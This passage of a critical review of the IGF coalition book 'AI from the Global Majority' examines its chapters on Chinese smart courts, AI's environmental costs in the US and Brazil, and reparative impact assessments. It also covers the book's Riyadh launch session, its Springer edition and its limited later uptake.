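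Chinese courts turned to AI because their judges were overloaded. In 2022, judges in local courts closed an average of 274 cases each, and some closed more than 400. In chapter 4, Zijing Liu, Shaoyu Liu and Yin Lin study "smart courts", which use AI to sort evidence, find similar cases and draft documents. They compiled 133 examples from 55 regions between 2017 and 2024 from published material, mainly yearly evaluations by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and describe only four local systems in any detail.

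- Shanghai's system, introduced in 2017, flags gaps and contradictions in criminal evidence.
- Zhejiang's suggests questions during trials and drafts judgments in simple cases, such as loans, traffic accidents and divorce.
- Suzhou's finds facts in case files and drafts legal documents.
- Shenzhen's, launched in June 2024, assists judges from filing to closure.

The Suzhou court reports more than 95 percent accuracy for its system's sections on the parties and the facts, but only about 70 percent completeness for draft judgments. Accuracy and completeness are different measures, since a complete draft can still be wrong. It would help to know whether judges find it quicker to check and finish such a draft than to write their own. Liu and colleagues announce in-depth interviews with judges who use the systems but report no results from them.

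Their conclusion also conflicts with their findings. They find that the technology has an "auxiliary role" and struggles with legal reasoning and complex cases, then conclude that language models "can be used as robot judges". Their evidence supports only the first claim. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so some of the technical objections are out of date, but better models would not remove their other worries, that a judge may anchor on the software's draft and that poorer regions may be unable to afford the systems. The first phase of Guangzhou's internet court alone needed a budget of 15.59 million yuan.

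### Environmental costs in the United States and Brazil

AI software runs on hardware that is built from mined materials and has to be powered and cooled. In chapter 21, Reia, Leach and Shah, of the University of Virginia, examine whether AI policy in the United States and Brazil deals with environmental justice, which concerns who suffers from environmental damage as well as how much of it there is. They analyse policy documents and published research, and take no measurements.

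"AI from the Global Majority" finds that US officials mostly treated AI as a solution to climate problems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI promoted using it to provide clean power but did not examine the power AI consumes. The federal research plan proposed only technical fixes, such as algorithms that use fewer resources. A Senate working group mentioned rising energy demand, but out of concern for costs and competition with China. Senator Markey introduced a bill on AI's environmental impacts in early 2024, but it had not moved since that February. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed part of this limited framework.

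Brazil's pending AI bill lists environmental protection among its principles and would require companies to report serious incidents, including severe environmental damage. That rule might cover a chemical spill, but it may not cover a data centre's heavy daily use of river water. Reia and colleagues note that industry groups oppose stricter rules on the grounds that such rules could make Brazil less attractive for data centres. They also cite an Instituto Pólis study that found 36 percent of Brazilian families spend at least half their monthly income on cooking fuel and electricity. Higher electricity prices would hurt these families badly, though the chapter gives no evidence that data centres have raised prices.

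Reia and colleagues want regulators to count "embodied carbon", the emissions from mining, manufacturing and transporting equipment before it is used. They suggest borrowing standards for measuring it from industries such as construction. They also want regulators to count the disposal of old hardware, water use, the displacement of communities, and child labour and dangerous conditions in cobalt mining. To bring these costs into policy, they propose linking the IGF with the UN climate conferences, consulting affected communities more seriously, and teaching data scientists about environmental harm.

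Their list is more useful than their numbers. They quote a *Forbes* column's estimate that training some AI models produces 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly equivalent to 300 cross-country flights. That is about 2,100 pounds a flight, which is one passenger's share, not the whole aircraft's emissions. They give no figures for the water or electricity that data centres use in Brazil.

The argument that the burden is unequal also varies by type of damage. Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a company emits it, but poorer countries suffer more because they are less able to cope with a changing climate. Water shortages and pollution from mines are local, so the burden depends on where companies build data centres and dig mines. Reia and colleagues have a good point about lithium in Chile, Bolivia and Argentina, but they would need to map data centres against water stress to show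 the same for computing.

### Racine's reparative impact assessment

In chapter 11, Racine proposes a way to make developers deal with such harms. An ordinary algorithmic impact assessment, done before a system goes into use, covers what harm the system might do and how to reduce it. Racine's reparative version also covers the past injustices that shaped the place where the system will operate, and requires action to repair them. Racine bases the proposal on existing research and doesn't test it.

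The chapter illustrates the method with an American company's mental health chatbot for rural India. In 2025, Racine expanded it from five steps to six and applied it to an AI-powered maternal health system in sub-Saharan Africa. The five original steps could work as follows for such a system:

1. *Historical research*: Librarians and archivists help the team learn how similar technologies have harmed people in the past. For maternal care, they might also look for clinics that mistreated poor women. The findings guide the choice of whom to consult.
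2. *Defining harms together*: Mothers, midwives and developers work out what would count as harm. Racine wants developers to compensate participants and to change the product in response to what they say.
3. *Control of data*: A community trust decides how developers may use patients' records. Developers also fill gaps in the data, for example on rural women, so that the system doesn't work only for city hospitals.
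4. *Monitoring*: The team keeps checking the system after launch, using measures that reflect local priorities. These might include whether women trust the clinic enough to return, as well as whether the software predicts complications correctly.
5. *Redress*: The developer supports local research centres, scholarships and access to computing, so that people in the region can build their own systems.

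Ordinary assessments can also include consultation and monitoring, so Racine departs from them most clearly in the first and last steps. The last step is also the most contestable. A company should normally pay for harm it causes, but Racine wants redress for inequalities that may be much older than the company. One possible defence is that the company profits from those inequalities, for instance through cheap labour or data, but that would need to be shown case by case. Community control could also fail some members of the community, since a trust run by male elders might not protect women's medical privacy.

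*Operationalizing Reparative Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a technical follow-up, makes parts of the method easier to check. It pairs the six steps with four tools: an audit trail of where data came from, a list of impacts written with the people affected, scoring criteria set by the community, and measures of how much skill and capacity pass to local partners. The audit trail comes with a database design and example records. The maternal health system in the paper is hypothetical, but the protocol includes an analysis of the burden of carrying out an assessment, the ways it could fail, and the risk that powerful interests could take control of the process.

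The risk of capture depends largely on who pays. Racine's chapter doesn't name a funder, an enforcing body or a penalty. The developer appears to be responsible for most of the measures, such as compensating participants and investing in computing. A developer that pays for its own assessment can choose agreeable participants, or abandon the project if redress costs too much, which would leave the women without the service. A public regulator would be more independent, but many of the countries concerned already struggle to enforce their data protection laws. For maternal care, the health ministry or foreign donor that buys the system may be the most practical enforcer, since it could withhold payment until the developer completes each step. The buyer would still need staff who can tell a serious assessment from a superficial one.

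## How was the report launched, and who has used it?

Belli launched the volume on 18 December 2024 at the IGF's annual meeting in Riyadh, in a session that the DAIG Coalition shared with a coalition on data and trust. The fullest transcript, Digital Watch's *DC-DNSI* (2024), is easy to miss because it carries the title of a different session, about an EU cybersecurity directive. The IGF's own captions, in *Data and AI Governance from the Global Majority* (2024), have gaps where the sound failed and end during the last talk.

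### Twenty speakers and one comment

Belli chaired the session, and twenty people spoke after him, fifteen of whom had written chapters. The other five were Ahmad Bhinder of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh; Ansgar Koene of the accounting firm EY; Melody Musoni of ECDPM, a European development think tank; Bianca Kremer, a colleague of Belli's at FGV who helped organise the session; and Stefanie Efstathiou, from the youth committee of the registry that runs the .eu domain. Gaspar was not on the speaker list and did not speak.

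Authors from 15 of the 25 chapters took part, counting Belli, but none from the four chapters in the book's last part. Okolo was also absent, so Efstathiou briefly described her RICE framework. Only four authors joined Belli in the room: Zijing Liu from Zhejiang University, Ying Lin from Brussels, and Rodrigo Gameiro and Catherine Bielick from MIT. The authors based in South Africa and India spoke online, where the organisers gave each speaker three minutes instead of five.

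According to the session page, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 DC-DAIG Data and AI Governance from the Global Majority* (2024), the moderators were to open a discussion after each half. But the talks took nearly all the time, and Belli could take only one comment, from Thiago Moraes, a doctoral researcher who had written for the coalition's 2023 volume. Moraes suggested that regional IGF meetings discuss cases like those in the book.

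No speaker disputed another's claims. Martynova described Russia's caution about regulating AI, and Rocco Saverino described Latin American plans for specialised regulators. Digital Watch lists this contrast among its "differences", but the two were talking about different places.

The session page also records that participants "agreed" to write a shorter report in 2025 linking the 2023 and 2024 volumes. In the transcript, Belli suggests this to anyone interested during his closing remarks, and nobody replies.

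### A Paris Agreement for AI, and other proposals

Bielick, an infectious disease doctor, made the most ambitious proposal. She wanted countries to treat unequal access to responsible AI as a global crisis, and to respond with an agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement on climate change. She took five features from it:

- *Unequal duties*: Every country takes part, but richer ones carry more of the burden, including sharing what they know.
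- *National priorities*: Each country decides what it needs from AI, much as each sets its own climate target, and together they agree on a global standard.
- *Regular reviews*: Countries report on their progress and accept some fixed requirements in each field. A "federated" audit system checks them while protecting privacy.
- *Finance*: Money and technology go to developing countries, both to build AI tools and to evaluate the results.
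- *A global stocktake*: Countries' separate results are added up to track the world's progress.

The second feature is the most attractive, because a hospital in Kampala and a court in São Paulo need different things from AI. The last is the hardest to copy. Climate negotiators can add up emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but access to responsible AI has no such common unit, and Bielick didn't suggest one. The Paris Agreement also has no penalty for a country that misses its target, so an AI version would do little about the weak enforcement that Belli and Okolo describe. The coalition listed the idea among the session's key proposals in its 2024 activity report.

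Guangyu Qiao-Franco's talk on military AI gave a reason to expect difficulty in negotiating an agreement on health care. She said that fewer than 20 developing countries contributed regularly to UN meetings on lethal autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2023. Most developing countries want a legal ban on these weapons, while richer countries favour voluntary declarations. No BRICS member had endorsed the two main declarations. She proposed an arms control regime that begins by assessing what each side needs. The same governments would have to negotiate an agreement on health care, though weapons are a harder case.

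Koene said that an organisation that buys an AI system often doesn't know what data went into it or whether anyone has tested it for bias, and has to rely on the supplier. He wanted legal duties to fall on whichever party can carry them out. This matters to countries that import most of their AI, because their regulators can reach the local buyer more easily than the foreign developer.

Isha Suri, of India's Centre for Internet and Society, summarised chapter 14, on false information. Some governments extend their criminal law, which risks censorship if they define falsehood broadly. Others give platforms more duties, but research in India found that platforms then remove too much content. Fact-checking schemes such as Meta's raise doubts about the checkers' independence, since Meta pays them. Suri also explained why platforms seldom fix the problem themselves. A team at YouTube tried to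 recommend more varied videos, but engagement fell and the team had to reverse some of the changes.

At the session, Kremer said that 90.5 percent of people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition are black or brown. She treated this figure as a measure of the technology's bias, but it can't measure that on its own. Police decide where to put the cameras and whose faces to load into the system, so even a perfectly accurate system could produce a lopsided result. A comparison with arrests made without the technology would help. Kremer is now trying to estimate what such arrests cost the people arrested and the economy, which Belli thought policymakers might find more persuasive than another appeal to human rights.

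Several authors added to or softened what they had written in their chapters. Lin warned that Chinese companies might use court data to build products for their own benefit, which she called "public input, but private output". Sizwe Snail Ka Mtuze was more favourable to South Africa's August 2024 framework than in his chapter, saying it "looks much better" than the earlier strategy. Rachel Leach argued that American companies' data centres were worsening droughts in Latin America, but did not name any sites. Nigatu rejected the choice between bringing neglected languages into AI in a way that exposes their speakers to surveillance and leaving those speakers unprotected. Nigatu also asked whether users could hold most of the power over moderation. Racine presented the five steps of her reparative assessment.

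### What the session shares with the Riyadh messages

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) ends each yearly meeting with a set of "messages" for decision-makers. The secretariat drew on more than 300 sessions for the *Riyadh IGF Messages* (2024), using takeaways submitted by the organisers, and published a draft the day after the report's launch. With so many sources, nobody can trace a shared idea to one session.

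| Subject | At the launch | In the Riyadh messages |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rules | Suri observed that many governments imitate EU law | Copying international approaches without adapting them "is not a sustainable solution" |
| Responsibility | Koene wanted duties to fall on those able to fulfil them | AI rules must match the roles of actors along the supply chain |
| Courts | Lin wanted transparency and a human in control | Court staff need training, and AI in courts should be transparent and secure |
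| Environment | Leach wanted AI's whole life cycle counted, from mining to disposal | Governments should set sustainability benchmarks, and companies should make hardware easier to repair and recycle |
| Language | Yonah Welker wanted smaller models built for regional languages | Local communities should help design technology that suits their languages |

Most of these ideas were common in AI policy by 2024. The messages never use the term "Global Majority", and they leave out data workers, colonial history, reparation and military AI. They treat the environmental burden as a problem for the whole internet and don't discuss whether AI's share of it falls mainly on poorer countries. They also warn that overregulation could hold back AI's benefits. At the launch, Martynova described a similar concern in Russian policy, and Qiao-Franco said that fears of hindering AI development had helped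 to discourage developing countries from taking part in the talks on military AI.

### The Springer edition

Belli told the audience in Riyadh that the printed copies were a preliminary version and asked for comments before formal publication. Springer published the book 16 months later, in April 2026. The contents pages posted by CyberBRICS (2026), a project that Belli directs, list the same 25 chapters in the same order as the preliminary version.

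Matching titles don't show how much the authors revised the text. Chapter 6, on Brazil and Chile, most clearly needed an update. Saverino, one of its authors, said at the launch that a new version of Brazil's AI bill had appeared on 28 November 2024, too late for the chapter to cover.

The bookseller Wildy lists the hardback at £199.99 and the e-book at £199.50, which many readers in the Global Majority will be unable to afford. But Belli and Gaspar have posted free copies of the chapters, which they describe as "non final versions" (*Pre-print AI From the Global Majority*, 2026).

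Belli calls the Springer volume the coalition's "latest Outcome Report" in an announcement that De Silva-Mitchell forwarded to another IGF coalition (*New book*, 2026). Although the volume is a 2026 book, authors submitted their essays in August 2024, before Chile had its data protection law and before South Africa published and then withdrew its draft AI policy.

### Few traces of use

At least two institutions have catalogued the 2024 edition. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists it but misspells Gaspar's name as "Gasper", so people searching for him may not find the entry. The state court of Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil, added the book to its digital library in July 2026. The court's librarians used the book's legal disclaimer as the summary and gave the book a single keyword, "Artificial Intelligence". Neither entry is evidence that a researcher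 or judge has relied on the book.

Like Racine, Okolo has developed a chapter elsewhere. *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (Okolo, 2024), a journal article from the same year, proposes the same RICE framework as chapter 7, so people can cite the framework without mentioning the IGF volume. Okolo and Raji (2026) take up the volume's theme but define the Global Majority differently. They add the Caribbean and Oceania, don't list the Middle East separately, and include only countries that have experienced social and economic marginalisation.

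Independent citations are harder to find. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for the report's title with its editors' names, and for the title of chapter 13, found no outside work that cites the book for a claim. Web searches for the report's title and the title of chapter 7 found none either. These searches did not cover the other chapters' titles, the spelling "Gasper", news archives or the medical database PubMed. They would also tend to miss law journals, especially those in Portuguese, where a book edited at a Brazilian law school is most likely to have readers. They may have missed some citations, but there is no sign yet of wide use.

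### The coalition's later work and the UN dialogue

The Data and AI Governance Coalition's *DAIG Activity Report 2025* (2025) does not include the shorter report planned for 2025 in its list of outputs. The only publication it lists is an updated edition of the 2023 volume on AI sovereignty, also from Springer. In July 2025, the coalition held a one-day event at FGV, "AI Safety from the Global Majority", with Brazilian regulators and diplomats, academics, and companies including Meta and the delivery platform iFood. Participants discussed regulation, risk assessment and transparency in generative AI.

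The coalition chose "AI Safety and Security" as the theme of its 2026 report and accepted papers until 15 May. It launched its first two reports at IGF meetings, so the next meeting would be the obvious place to launch the third. That meeting runs from 14 to 18 December in Nairobi, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 opens call for session proposals for Nairobi meeting* (2026).

The UN has also opened a much larger forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs' summary lists the gap between countries with and without AI as a recurring theme, along with human rights, the protection of children, and the need for more skills and infrastructure.

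Civil society groups used the occasion to make arguments similar to those in the coalition's volume. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority* describes a submission by the Tech Global Institute, which objected that rules and priorities from the Global North still dominate the debate and that governance leaves a gap around data extraction. The institute asked for regional AI audit units and for developers to disclose how often their systems fail in each language and for each gender. These figures would provide some of the evidence on neglected languages that Talat and Nigatu lacked.

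CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, an international alliance of technology companies and NGOs, urged the UN in a joint submission (2026) to look beyond nuclear and biological risks when it discusses AI safety, and to consider the exploitation of data labellers, including the particular effects on women. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) accuses large technology firms of using open-source licences to obtain unpaid local labour, and calls for communities to share in the benefits of their data. That essay is not a submission, but the organisation says it bases its work on the UN dialogue on the framework behind the essay.

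After the Geneva meeting, five civil society coalitions welcomed the dialogue but criticised the limited role of civil society and marginalised groups, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network. They asked for better representation of organisations from developing countries next time.

It is unconfirmed whether any of these groups cites Belli and Gaspar's volume. Their arguments resemble the volume's, but this is weak evidence that they used it, because researchers and activists were making the same complaints about data, labour and rule-making by the Global North before 2024.
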